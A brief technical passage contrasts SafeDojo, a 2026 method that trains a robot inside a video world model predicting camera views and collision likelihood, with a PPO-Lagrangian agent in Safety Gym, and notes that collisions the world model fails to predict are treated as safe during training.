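*SafeDojo* (2026) avoids physical accidents by training the robot inside a video world model, which predicts what the camera would see after each action and how likely a collision is. If the model fails to predict a collision, the robot trains as though the movement were safe, whereas a PPO-Lagrangian agent in Safety Gym learns from every collision that its cost function covers.
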